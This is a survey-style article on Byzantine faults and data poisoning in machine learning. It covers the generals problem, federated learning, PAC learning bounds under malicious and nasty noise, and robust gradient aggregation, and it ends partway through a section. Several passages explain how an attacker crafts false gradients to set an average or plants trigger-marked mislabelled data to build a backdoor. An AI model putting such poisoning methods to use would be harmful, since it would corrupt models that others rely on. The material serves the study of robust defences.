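# Byzantine data poisoning in machine learning: from the Byzantine generals problem to corrupted training and input data

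## Byzantine failure and how it enters machine learning

A Byzantine failure is a fault in which one part of a system may behave in any way. It may stop responding, give wrong answers, send different messages to different recipients, or work with other faulty parts to mislead the rest. The term comes from distributed computing, the study of systems in which several computers work on one task by exchanging messages, and it covers both malfunctions and malicious behavior.

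Machine learning researchers adopted the idea in the 2010s, when much of their own work had become distributed. A large model may be trained on thousands of processors, a phone keyboard may learn from the typing of millions of people, and a language model may learn from documents that anyone can publish. Some of those processors, users or documents may supply false information, by accident or on purpose. In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately alters or adds training examples so that the learning algorithm, while running exactly as designed, produces a worse model or one that behaves as the attacker intends. Research on Byzantine machine learning studies what a learner can still achieve when up to f of its n contributors supply false information and nobody knows which ones.

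### The generals problem

Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) stated the problem in plain terms in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*. Processors exchange messages in pairs, and faulty ones may send false messages while the rest always report accurately. According to Lamport, people working on the SIFT project at the research institute SRI had formulated the problem before he arrived there. Two years after the paper, the three retold the problem as a story, because Lamport had noticed how much attention the dining philosophers puzzle drew and concluded that a story was the best way to attract interest. The generals were Albanian at first, but became Byzantine after a colleague pointed out that there were Albanians outside Albania.

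In the story, as Lamport, Shostak and Pease tell it in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), several divisions of an army camp around an enemy city, each under its own general. The generals can communicate only by messenger and must settle on a common plan. Some of them may be traitors, who can do whatever they like. A solution has to meet two conditions:

- **Condition A:** all loyal generals decide on the same plan.
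- **Condition B:** a small number of traitors cannot make the loyal generals adopt a bad plan.

Each general observes the enemy and sends the others an opinion, such as "attack" or "retreat". Everyone then combines the n opinions by the same method, for instance a majority vote. If all loyal generals hold the same list of opinions, they reach the same plan, and if the method is robust, a few false entries do little harm. But a traitor can send "attack" to one general and "retreat" to another, so that their lists differ. The generals can compare the messages they received to detect this, but a traitor can then misreport what a loyal general said.

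Lamport and colleagues therefore break the problem down to one sender at a time. A commanding general sends an order to n − 1 lieutenants, and the method must satisfy two "interactive consistency" conditions:

- **IC1:** all loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- **IC2:** if the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order the commander sends.

The generals then run the method n times, with each general acting as commander once. Every loyal general ends up with the same list of opinions, and the entries for loyal generals are correct.

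With three generals and one traitor this is impossible. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. IC2 requires Lieutenant 1 to attack. Now suppose the commander is the traitor and orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2, who is now loyal, reports the order to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has received the same two messages as before and cannot tell who lied, so Lieutenant 1 must again attack. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat, because that was the commander's direct order. The two loyal lieutenants take different actions, which violates IC1. Lamport and colleagues warn readers to distrust such informal arguments, because they have seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results, and refer to the 1980 paper for the rigorous version.

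The general bound follows from the case of three generals and one traitor, which has no solution. Suppose some method let 3f generals withstand f traitors. Three generals could then use it by each simulating f of the 3f generals. If one of the three were a traitor, at most f of the simulated generals would be traitors, so the method would still work and the three generals would withstand one traitor, which is impossible. At least 3f + 1 generals are therefore necessary.

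Requiring only approximate agreement does not reduce the number of generals needed. Suppose the commander names a time of attack, and loyal lieutenants need only act within ten minutes of one another, and of the commander's time if the commander is loyal. A method that achieved this with three generals would also solve the original problem, with 1:00 as a code for "attack" and 2:00 for "retreat". A lieutenant who settles on a time of 1:10 or earlier attacks, one who settles on 1:50 or later retreats, and one in between copies the other lieutenant's decision, or retreats if the other is also undecided. Two loyal lieutenants settle on times at most ten minutes apart, so one cannot choose 1:10 or earlier while the other chooses 1:50 or later.

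### Four generals and one traitor

All this concerns "oral" messages, whose content is entirely under the sender's control, as with ordinary messages between computers. Lamport and colleagues assume that every message arrives intact, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that the receiver can notice when a message fails to come. Under those assumptions 3f + 1 generals are also enough. For four generals and one traitor the method has three steps:

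1. The commander sends an order to each of the three lieutenants. A lieutenant who receives nothing assumes "retreat".
2. Each lieutenant passes on the order received to the other two.
3. Each lieutenant takes the majority of the three values now in hand, one from the commander and two from colleagues.

Suppose the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but Lieutenant 3 is a traitor who reports "retreat" to the other two lieutenants. Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander and Lieutenant 2, and "retreat" from Lieutenant 3, so Lieutenant 1 follows the majority and attacks. Lieutenant 2 also receives two "attack" messages and one "retreat", and attacks. Lieutenant 3 would be outvoted two to one even if it sent a different false message or told each lieutenant something different.

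The commander can also be the traitor. Imperial College London's lecture notes on *The Byzantine Generals Problem* work through a case in which the commander sends different orders to two lieutenants and nothing to the third. If Lieutenant 1 receives "attack", Lieutenant 2 receives "retreat", and Lieutenant 3 receives nothing, the silence counts as "retreat". All three lieutenants are loyal, so they truthfully pass on what they have. After the second step, each holds one "attack" and two "retreats", so all three retreat. Because the commander gave no single true order, the method ensures only that the loyal lieutenants act together.

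To withstand more than one traitor, the second step becomes recursive. Each lieutenant passes on the order by acting as commander in a smaller run of the same method, designed to withstand one traitor fewer. The number of messages grows quickly, from 9 for four generals withstanding one traitor to 156 for seven generals withstanding two. Withstanding f traitors also takes f + 1 rounds of messages, and Lamport and colleagues cite a proof by Fischer and Lynch that no method can use fewer.

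If messages carry signatures that nobody can forge, the commander-and-lieutenants problem has a solution for any number of traitors. A traitorous commander with two loyal lieutenants can still sign "attack" for one and "retreat" for the other. But when the lieutenants exchange their orders, each sees two contradictory orders signed by the commander. Both then know that the commander is the traitor, and they reach the same decision by applying the same fixed rule to the same pair of orders.

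### Training with many workers and one server

A machine-learning model is essentially a long list of numbers, its parameters, written θ. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, which measures the model's error on some data. The gradient is a vector that gives the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter, and a small step against it reduces the loss. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, takes many such steps, computing each gradient on a small random sample of the data.

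When n workers share the labour, training runs in rounds. The server sends the current parameters to every worker. Worker i draws a sample from its own data, computes a gradient gᵢ and returns it. The server combines the n vectors and updates the model:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − γ · F(g₁, …, gₙ)

Here t counts the rounds, γ is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and F is the aggregation rule, usually the average. If a model has one parameter, currently 10, and three workers send gradients of 4, 5 and 6, the average is 5, and a learning rate of 0.1 moves the parameter to 9.5. If a fourth worker sends −95, the average becomes −20 and the parameter moves to 12, in the wrong direction.

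Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, applied the idea of Byzantine failure to this scheme. By then, training ran on many machines (they mention an image classifier that Google reportedly trained on 16,000 processors), and more machines mean more faults. Engineers commonly mask faults by replication, in which every machine performs every step and all of them agree on the outcome, but Blanchard and colleagues explain that this suits training badly. If all workers agree on a data sample and each computes the update from it, they repeat one another's work, which defeats the purpose of distributing it. If they agree only on an update that one of them proposes, the others cannot check that the proposer computed it from real data.

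In their model, which has since become the usual one, up to f of the n workers are Byzantine and may send any vector in any round. The server is reliable and treats a missing vector as a vector of zeros. The honest workers' gradients are independent draws from one distribution and are correct on average. Whoever controls the Byzantine workers knows the aggregation rule, sees the honest workers' vectors, and can coordinate all f Byzantine workers.

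Federated learning is the form of distributed training in which outsiders most obviously take part. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed it in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* for phones, whose data are often too private or too bulky to collect. In each round the server picks a random fraction of the phones and sends them the current model. Each phone improves the model on its own data, and the server averages the results, giving more weight to phones with more examples. If every phone takes one gradient step on all its data, this is the update formula above with a weighted average for F. McMahan and colleagues recommend a version called federated averaging, in which each phone takes several steps before reporting to reduce communication.

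Because people type differently, honest updates in this setting do not come from a single distribution, which violates Blanchard and colleagues' assumption about honest workers. The server also has no access to the training data, so it cannot use them to check an update. McMahan and colleagues listed clients that send corrupted updates among the practical problems outside their scope.

The influence of one false participant in federated learning depends on who takes part. *Cross-device* federated learning uses huge numbers of phones or similar devices, while *cross-silo* uses a few organisations such as hospitals or banks. The best-known systems in production are cross-device, according to *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025). *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes one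 of them, a Japanese language model for Google's phone keyboard. Training took 3,000 rounds with 6,500 phones in each, and 8.5 million different phones contributed, so each phone took part in a little over two rounds on average. A hospital in a group of ten would typically take part in every round and make up a tenth of the participants.

The same paper describes a design change at Google. In the older system, the phone computed the gradient. In the new one, it uploads encrypted training data, and secure hardware on the server side computes the gradients with published code. Daly and colleagues built the new system for privacy and do not discuss poisoning, but it also prevents the owner of a tampered phone from choosing the gradient, though the owner can still upload false data. Most research on attacks assumes the older design. Even a September 2026 survey, *Upholding Robustness in Federated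 Learning* by Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, describes federated learning as clients training locally and sending in their updates.

### What carries over from the generals

A trusted server ensures condition A, agreement among the honest participants. Every worker reports only to the server, so none can send conflicting messages to different recipients, and the server sends the same new model to all of them. This makes the recursive exchange of messages unnecessary. The agreement problem returns when there is no trusted server. *Genuinely distributed Byzantine machine learning*, by El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, addresses this case because earlier methods all relied on the server.

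Lamport and colleagues call condition B "hard to formalize", because one would have to say exactly what a bad plan is, and their 1982 paper does not attempt it. They propose a majority vote, arguing that a few traitors can change the result only if the loyal generals were almost evenly split, in which case neither plan can count as bad. For values that have an order, they suggest the median as an alternative.

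The median works well for single numbers because it always lies within the range of the honest values if fewer than half of the values are false. But a gradient is a vector with perhaps billions of entries, and vectors have no natural order from which to take a median. Training also differs more fundamentally from reliable computing, where majority voting assumes that all sound processors produce the same output from the same input. Honest workers in training are expected to produce different gradients, since each uses a different sample. A false gradient can go unnoticed among these differences, whereas a false vote would stand out among identical votes.

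Later work supplied the missing definition of a bad plan. A combined update is worse the farther it lies from the average of the honest updates, relative to their spread around that average. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) defines a rule's robustness coefficient κ as the worst case of this ratio, with both distances squared, over all possible inputs and choices of who is honest. Dividing by the honest spread quantifies the 1982 defence of majority voting, because liars must have little effect when the honest participants nearly agree, but a larger error is tolerable when they disagree.

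Bareilles and colleagues show that, under this definition, κ can be finite only if n > 2f, and that no rule has a κ below f/(n − 2f). With ten workers and one liar, this lower bound is 1/8. With four liars it is 2, so the worst-case squared error of any rule is at least twice the honest spread. With five liars no guarantee is possible, because the server, like Lieutenant 1, cannot tell which of two equal camps is honest.

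The share of liars a system can tolerate thus rises from under a third to under a half when a trusted server handles agreement. Signatures have a similar effect in the generals problem. They let the loyal generals agree on each order despite any number of traitors, but according to Lamport's account of the 1980 paper, tolerating f faulty processors still takes 2f + 1 processors in total. This leaves a loyal majority, which a vote needs to protect against a bad plan.

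### A ladder of faults

The worst fault a worker can have is sending arbitrary false information. Milder faults are far more common, and they differ in what information their source has, what it controls and what it can adapt to.

| Fault | Knowledge behind it | Control | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | None | Whether a message arrives | None |
| Random noise | None | None; chance sets each error | None |
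| Poisoned data on an obedient worker | From nothing to full knowledge of the current model | The worker's data, and through them its gradient | To the changing model, if the attacker can keep altering data during training |
| Arbitrary messages | In theory the aggregation rule and every honest vector | The vectors that up to f workers send | To everything that happens, round by round |

Crashes are routine in large training runs. In *FailBench*, Aljbab and Barrak (2026) cite more than 400 interruptions in 54 days during the training of Meta's largest Llama 3 model. They also killed worker processes in seven kinds of distributed training, and six configurations halted completely after losing one worker. Such crashes are expensive, but they don't put false numbers into the model, and training can usually resume from a saved copy. This recovery assumes that the surviving machines work correctly.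 Tolerating crashes also takes fewer machines, since standard protocols need 2f + 1 machines to reach agreement despite f crashes and 3f + 1 to do so despite f Byzantine faults. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) applies the lower figure to groups of language-model agents by treating their wrong answers as crashes, which is valid only if the errors are not adversarial.

**Random noise** puts wrong numbers into the model. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Kairouz et al., 2019) gives the example of a user who accidentally marks a recommendation as irrelevant. Such errors have no consistent direction, so they tend to cancel out as the amount of data grows. Some unintentional errors don't cancel out. A bug that inverts the pixels of every picture on a phone, another example from the paper, skews the data the same way each time, so it resembles deliberate poisoning.

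An example in the 1982 paper shows how much harder it is to guard against an intelligent opponent than against chance. To stop a randomly malfunctioning machine from forging a signature, it is enough to multiply each message by a secret odd number and use the remainder after division by some large P as the signature. A random fault produces the right value with probability 1/P. If a malicious person is operating a working machine, Lamport and colleagues say, designing the signature becomes a cryptography problem.

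**Poisoned data on a correctly functioning worker** is the first level of failure that involves an attacker. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, describe the worker as following the prescribed algorithm correctly on data from the wrong distribution. In an example from Kairouz and colleagues, an attacker adds a small visual mark to pictures of green cars and labels them "bird". The worker then computes a correct gradient from these pictures. The attacker can cause only gradients that some data set would produce, and an attacker who supplies data once, before training starts, cannot react to anything that happens later.

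**Arbitrary messages** remove that restriction, since the attacker writes the vector directly. This is called a gradient attack, or model poisoning, and it is Byzantine failure in the full sense. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) assumes that misbehaving workers can see everything that passes between honest workers and the server. Kairouz and colleagues point out that an attacker with that view can give a false vector about the same size and spread as the honest ones, which makes it hard to detect. Real attackers will usually know less. Someone who controls a few phones sees the model only in rounds when the server selects one of them, and may have to plan the attack using an outdated copy. Farhadkhani and colleagues report the objection that, for this reason, truly arbitrary behaviour is largely a fiction. The assumption is still useful in proofs, because a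 guarantee that holds against an attacker who knows everything also holds against one who knows less.

Researchers use "Byzantine" in different ways. *Byzantine Machine Learning: A Primer*, for example, applies it both to machines with corrupt data and to machines that misbehave arbitrarily. This is defensible because a Byzantine worker can fall silent, send noise or return the gradient of poisoned data, so a method that tolerates f arbitrary workers also tolerates f workers with any of these milder faults. But the guarantee depends on how many workers are faulty, however mild each fault is. If one label in a hundred is wrong on every phone, then every phone is faulty, f equals n, and a guarantee for f < n/2 does not apply, even though the corruption rate η, the share of wrong data points, is only 1%. Kairouz and colleagues note that far more clients may be open to data poisoning than to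 direct manipulation of their updates. It is hard to tell in advance whether a weaker attack on many workers is worse than a stronger one on a few.

An attacker's aim is separate from the rung. An availability attack aims to make the model fail on ordinary inputs. A backdoor makes the model misbehave only when a chosen trigger appears, such as the mark on the green cars. Byzantine research has mostly dealt with availability attacks, and Kairouz and colleagues warn that defences built for them often fail against backdoors.

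### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about these faults comes from proofs, simulated attacks, experiments on real models and observation of deployed systems. A proof covers every attack that its assumptions allow, including those nobody has thought of, but it does not apply to systems that break the assumptions, and federated systems break several. Simulated attacks can show that a defence fails. If a defence survives them, the result holds only for the attacks tried, often on small data sets. Experiments on real models measure the damage at a realistic scale, but the experimenters usually plant the false data themselves, which leaves open how an outsider would insert it. Observation of deployed systems provides the only direct evidence of what has happened in practice, though it misses attacks that nobody noticed.

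## Proofs about one dataset: random noise against chosen corruption

The simplest proofs about false data consider one learner (a training algorithm) and one dataset, with no workers, servers or rounds of training. A fraction η of the examples may be wrong, and the proofs establish the lowest error that any method can guarantee. When a tenth of the examples are wrong, this error ranges from almost zero to a fifth of all predictions, depending on whether the wrong examples are random or chosen by an adversary, and on what the adversary may change.

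### Learning to a given error

Most of these proofs use the probably approximately correct (PAC) learning framework, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) illustrates it with a child who learns to recognise dogs from pictures that an adult labels. In general, inputs x come from an unknown distribution D, and a target rule c gives each input its correct label, 0 or 1. The learner knows a class of candidate rules that includes c. It receives m labelled examples and outputs a rule h, called the hypothesis.

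The error of h is the probability that h(x) differs from c(x) on a new input x drawn from D. A method learns to error ε with confidence 1 − δ if, for every target rule in the class and every D, its hypothesis has error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The definition allows some error because a sample may miss very rare inputs, and some chance of failure because a sample may by chance be unrepresentative.

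Corruption changes the examples that the learner receives, but success still means a low error on clean inputs. Three models of corruption matter most here:

- **Random classification noise:** each label flips with probability η, independently of everything else. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, credits this model to Angluin and Laird, who proposed it in 1988.
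- **Malicious noise:** each example has a probability η of falling into the hands of an adversary, who may replace both the input and the label with anything. The model goes back to Valiant (1985), in *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions*.
- **Nasty noise:** the adversary first sees the whole dataset, then picks which examples to replace, up to a fraction of about η. This adversary can therefore remove the most informative good examples as well as add bad ones.

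### Why random flips cancel out

An obvious strategy for the learner is to pick the candidate rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. Researchers call this empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Under random flips, a hypothesis with true error e disagrees with a label in two cases. Either the hypothesis is wrong and the label is intact, which has probability (1 − η)e, or the hypothesis is right and the label has flipped, which has probability η(1 − e). Together these give

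disagreement rate = η + (1 − 2η)e

If η is 40%, a perfect rule disagrees with 40% of the labels, and a rule with 10% error disagrees with 42%. The noise shrinks the gap between the two rules from ten percentage points to two, but the better rule still disagrees with fewer labels, as it does for any η below one half. At exactly one half, every rule disagrees with half the labels, and the data contain no information.

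The learner then needs enough data to see the smaller gap. With N candidate rules, a sufficient number of examples is

m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

For 1,000 candidate rules, ε = 10% and δ = 5%, this comes to about 3,300 examples at a noise rate of 10%, 53,000 at 40% and 5.3 million at 49%. The learner does not need to know the noise rate η in advance. The true rule disagrees with a fraction η of the labels on average, so the learner can estimate η well from the lowest disagreement rate among the candidate rules in a large sample.

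However, finding the rule with the fewest disagreements may take too long. Diochnos reproduces a proof that the task is NP-hard even for rules as simple as "features 1 and 3 are both present", so no known method solves every case quickly. Other methods can still learn these simple rules efficiently from noisy labels.

An adversary who flips labels is more dangerous than random noise only if they control where the errors fall. Suppose chance selects a fraction η of the examples, and the adversary then decides whether to flip each selected label. The number of examples given above is still enough, because each selected label the adversary leaves alone gives the true rule one fewer disagreement and lowers any other rule's count by at most one.

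### Making two truths look alike

Malicious noise gives the adversary that control, because the adversary can replace the input too. Kearns and Li proved in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* that no method can guarantee an error below ε if the malicious noise rate η is ε/(1 + ε) or more. To guarantee an error below 10%, this rate must be under 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%. The result holds for practically any class of rules, however much data and computing power the learner has.

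Their proof uses the *method of induced distributions*. The adversary arranges the corruption so that two different truths produce the same data, and any hypothesis that is good under one truth is bad under the other. Diochnos gives a short version with only two inputs. For example, suppose 90% of the messages reaching a mail filter are identical newsletters, which the user wants, and 10% are identical invoices. Under rule A the user wants the invoices too, and under rule B they are spam. A filter that gets the invoices wrong has an error of 10%, so it misses the goal of staying below 10%.

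Whenever the adversary may replace an example, the replacement is an invoice with the wrong label. At a noise rate of 1/11, the learner's first 1,100 examples contain on average:

- 900 newsletters labelled "wanted"
- 100 invoices with the correct label
- 100 invoices with the wrong label

If rule A is true, the 100 correct labels are "wanted" and the 100 wrong ones are "spam", and if rule B is true, the reverse holds. In both cases the learner receives 100 invoices with each label, just as Lieutenant 1 received the same two messages whether the commander or the other lieutenant was the traitor. A billion examples would have the same proportions. At noise rates above 1/11, the adversary can produce the same mixture by returning some examples unchanged.

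Random flips at the same rate would do little harm here. Of 1,100 examples, about 990 would be newsletters and 110 invoices, so about 90 of the 100 flips would land on newsletters and only ten on invoices. Correct labels would far outnumber wrong ones in both groups, by about 100 to 10 among the invoices. The adversary does more damage with the same number of errors by putting them all where the two rules differ.

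Kearns and Li allow their adversary unlimited computing power and knowledge of the learner's internal state, but the adversary in this proof uses neither. It supplies the same false example every time, whatever the learner does. Someone who planted false data before training and never saw the model could do the same if they knew the correct rule and which inputs were rare enough to overwhelm.

When the noise rate is just below the limit, learning is possible but needs a lot of data. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that the number of examples must grow at least in proportion to ε/Δ², where Δ is the limit minus the noise rate. For ε = 10%, ε/Δ² is about 840 at a noise rate of 8% and 121,000 at 9%.

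### The best error at a given rate of corruption

The same bound gives the lowest error a learner can guarantee at a fixed rate of malicious noise. Solving η = ε/(1 + ε) for ε gives ε = η/(1 − η), which is about 11.1% when η is 10%. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) states that, given enough data, a learner achieves this error by picking the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples.

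This floor applies to deterministic hypotheses, which always give the same answer to the same input. A hypothesis that tosses a coin for each invoice on which the two rules disagree is wrong on half of those invoices under either rule, so its error is half as large, about 5.6%. Kearns and Li remark that their results also hold for hypotheses that toss coins, but their main bound fails in this example.

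Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed in 1999 that no learner can get its error below half the deterministic error. Their method reached that limit only with more examples than there are possible inputs. With a reasonable number of examples, its error was 6/7 of the deterministic error, or about 9.5% at a noise rate of 10%. They asked whether an efficient method could reach one half, and Blanc found one in 2026.

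Blanc's algorithm keeps a weighted mixture of candidate rules. For each input, it turns the mixture's vote into a probability, so a unanimous vote gives a definite label and an even split gives a coin toss. The algorithm then searches for the candidate rule that, if true, would make the current hypothesis look worst. If the error would still be within the guarantee, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it gives that rule more weight in the mixture and repeats the search.

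The algorithm does not require η as an input. The number of examples it needs grows in proportion to the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that the candidate rules can label in every possible way. Each search is a version of ERM, so the algorithm is fast only for classes where ERM is fast.

The advantage of tossing coins also depends on one input making up a large share of the data, as the invoices do. If no single input is common, we can toss the coin once for each possible input and keep the results, which gives a deterministic hypothesis that does about as well.

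### Nasty noise

An adversary who can also delete good examples is more powerful. Bshouty et al. showed in *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* that the best error a deterministic learner can guarantee is then 2η, or 20% when η is 10%. In the mail example, if invoices make up 20% of messages, a sample of 1,000 contains about 200 of them. The adversary relabels 100, and the learner again sees equal numbers of both labels on invoices. Under malicious noise at the same rate, the adversary could do this only if invoices made up no more than 11.1% of messages, because the correctly labelled invoices stay in the data and the adversary must add an equal number of mislabelled ones.

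The attack also works when the messages differ. Diochnos gives an example in which every input is equally likely and the correct label depends only on how many features are present. The adversary selects groups of inputs that make up slightly more than ε of the data and flips just over half the labels in each group. ERM then learns the wrong label for every input in those groups. The adversary can therefore force an error of 10% by corrupting slightly more than 5% of the examples. Diochnos uses "noise" only when the examples to corrupt are chosen at random, and therefore classes nasty noise as poisoning.

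The table gives the lowest errors any learner can guarantee at a 10% corruption rate, apart from a margin that shrinks with more data. The figures for randomised hypotheses come from Blanc.

| Corruption | Deterministic hypothesis | Randomised hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Random label flips | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Malicious noise | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| Nasty noise, labels only | 20% | 10% |
| Nasty noise | 20% | 15% |
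| Nasty noise, learner knows D | 20% | 10% |

The last two rows show that knowing what clean inputs look like can reduce the harm from corrupted labelled data. A nasty adversary can change how common each kind of input appears to be, and a learner that knows D can detect this. The learner can do so without a full description of D if it has a clean sample of unlabelled inputs somewhat larger than the labelled dataset.

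In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2026, first released in 2025), Blanc, Huang and colleagues study how much the power to choose examples matters when the learner must also be efficient. They find that it matters little if the learner has to work for every distribution. They convert any efficient method with error ε under malicious noise into an efficient one with error about ε(1 − η) + η under nasty noise at the same noise rate η. At η = 10%, this turns the 11.1% and 5.6% in the table into 20% and 15%, the best possible values.

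If the learner only has to work for one known distribution, the gap can be arbitrarily large. For any ratio, say 100, Blanc and colleagues construct a class of rules that an efficient method can learn accurately despite some rate of malicious noise. With nasty noise at a hundredth of that rate, no efficient method reaches even 51% accuracy. The proof relies on a standard assumption in cryptography, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

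The construction relies on contradictory pairs, in which the same input appears with both labels. Under malicious noise, the learner can tell from such a pair that the adversary supplied at least one of the two examples. A nasty adversary can avoid this by deleting the honest example. For methods that ignore contradictory pairs, the gap is at most about a factor of two. The classes with larger gaps are artificial, so the result proves that large gaps can exist but not that they are common.

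### Estimating an average

The same difference between noise and chosen corruption appears in the simpler task of estimating the average of some numbers. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) writes malicious noise as a mixture, (1 − η)D + ηA, where A is any distribution the adversary chooses. The statistician Peter Huber studied such mixtures in 1964 in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*. Under *Huber contamination*, each number comes from the distribution of interest with probability 1 − η and from some other, arbitrary distribution with probability η.

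The *breakdown point* of an estimator is the smallest fraction of the data that someone must replace to push the estimate as far away as they like. Take the ten numbers from 11 to 20, whose mean and median are both 15.5, and replace the smallest ones with 1,000:

| Numbers replaced | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| 1 | 114.4 | 16.5 |
| 4 | 410.5 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 509 | 510 |

One false number can move the mean anywhere, so the mean's breakdown point is one in ten for this dataset and approaches zero as datasets grow. The median stays between 11 and 20 until half the numbers are false. No sensible estimator has a breakdown point above one half, and the same limit applies to aggregation rules.

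An estimate with a high breakdown point can still be inaccurate. Suppose the honest numbers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Without corruption, the mean of 100 numbers is typically off by 0.1 and the mean of 10,000 by 0.01, so enough data can make the error as small as needed. Suppose instead that 10% of the numbers are false and all lie far above the rest. The lower half of the data then consists entirely of honest numbers and contains 50/90, or 55.6%, of them. The median therefore sits at the 55.6th percentile of the honest numbers, which is 0.14 standard deviations too high. With more data, the median gets closer to this wrong value.

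No other estimator can guarantee a smaller error, for the same reason as in the mail example. Two bell curves whose centres are 0.28 standard deviations apart overlap so much that contaminating 10% of each can make their data identical. Any estimate is therefore off by at least 0.14 standard deviations for one of the two centres. The curves differ in 11.1% of their probability, or η/(1 − η), which is also the largest share of invoices that a malicious adversary can make ambiguous.

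### Averages of long vectors

To average gradients reliably, a server needs an estimator that works in many dimensions. The error of an obvious choice, the median of each coordinate taken separately, can grow with the number of dimensions. If contamination can shift every coordinate's median by 0.14, the total error in d dimensions is 0.14 × √d, which is 1.4 for 100 coordinates and 14 for 10,000.

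An adversary can cause this error with vectors that look ordinary. Suppose the vectors have 10,000 coordinates, which vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and each false vector lies one standard deviation above the true average in every coordinate. No single coordinate looks suspicious. Each false vector is √10,000 = 100 away from the true average, but a typical honest vector is also about 100 away, because its small random deviations add up across all the coordinates, so discarding the most distant vectors would not remove the false ones.

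Older estimators such as the Tukey median avoid the growth with √d, but the known ways of computing them exactly take far too long in high dimensions. In 2016, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues published a fast alternative in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*. It looks for directions in which the data vary more than honest data would. In the example, the honest vectors deviate from the average in many directions, while the false ones all deviate in the same one. Along that direction, the false vectors lie 100 standard deviations out and most honest ones within two, so the false vectors raise the variance from 1 to about 900.

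This method, known as spectral filtering, repeats a few steps:

1. Compute the average of the remaining vectors and find the direction in which they vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is close to what honest data would produce, return the average.
3. Otherwise, remove or give less weight to the vectors that lie farthest out in that direction, and start again.

The removal threshold ensures that, on average, the filter removes more false weight than honest weight. The filter works because false vectors cannot move the average far without increasing the variance. To shift the average by s in some direction, a fraction η of false vectors must lie about s/η away in that direction, which adds roughly s²/η to the variance. At η = 10%, a shift of one standard deviation adds about 9 to a variance that should be 1. False vectors that keep the variance below 2 in every direction can shift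 the average by only about a third of a standard deviation, regardless of the number of coordinates.

For data that follow a bell curve in every direction, Diakonikolas and colleagues obtain an error proportional to η, apart from a logarithmic factor, even against an adversary who inspects the data before choosing what to replace. Work on robust estimation calls this model *strong contamination*, and it is the same as nasty noise. More data cannot remove the remaining error, and the number of vectors the method needs grows at least in proportion to the number of coordinates. A server with 100 workers and a model with a billion parameters has far too few vectors.

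### What these proofs assume

The impossibility proofs concern the worst case. Mahloujifar et al. (2018) point out that Kearns and Li's argument relies on both wrong labels and a carefully chosen distribution, like the mail in which exactly 10% of messages are identical invoices. The same share of false examples may do less harm on a real dataset. The proofs rule out a guarantee that covers every distribution, so a better guarantee requires assuming something about the data or verifying part of it.

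The positive results also depend on strong assumptions. The learning guarantees assume that one of the candidate rules is exactly right and that future inputs come from the same distribution as the clean training data. Many also require finding the rule that has the fewest disagreements with the training data, which ordinary neural network training is not guaranteed to do, so experiments are needed to measure how much false labels harm real networks. Spectral filtering assumes that honest vectors come from one distribution with a known limit on its spread, but users of a federated system differ from one another, so an honest user with unusual data can look like an attacker.

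Most of these proofs also assume that the dataset is complete before learning starts, so they do not cover an adversary who sees the model change from round to round and chooses the next corruption in response. Kearns and Li are an exception, since they let the adversary choose each false example based on everything the learner has computed so far. The learning proofs all measure success by the average error on clean inputs. A backdoor whose trigger never occurs in those inputs adds nothing to this error, so a learner can meet the guarantee and still produce a model that an attacker controls.

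## Proofs about training with lying workers

In distributed training, the server combines the workers' vectors thousands of times, while the lying workers watch the model change and adapt what they send. Proofs first bound the damage f lying workers can do in one round, then show how that damage adds up over a training run.

### One liar against the average

Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single lying worker can set a plain average of the workers' gradients to any value. For example, suppose five honest workers training a one-parameter model send gradients of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which add up to 5 and average 1.0. A sixth worker can make the average of all six equal u by sending 6u − 5. Sending −50 makes the average −7.5, and sending 13 makes it 3.

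The same trick works on vectors, one coordinate at a time, and on weighted averages. Giving the liar a weight of zero would stop the attack, but the server would first have to identify the liar. A liar who cannot see the honest gradients cannot set the average to an exact value, but can still move the model very far by sending a huge vector.

One obvious repair is to pick the worker's vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. Blanchard and colleagues show that this withstands one liar but not two. If we add a seventh worker to the example and the two liars send −59 and −9, the −59 pulls the average of all seven numbers to exactly −9, which is what the other liar sent. The average is always the point with the smallest sum of squared distances to the numbers, so the server picks −9.

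### Rules that limit a liar's influence

The *coordinate-wise median* takes the median of each parameter separately. When the liar sends −50, the sorted values are −50, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, and the median is 0.95.

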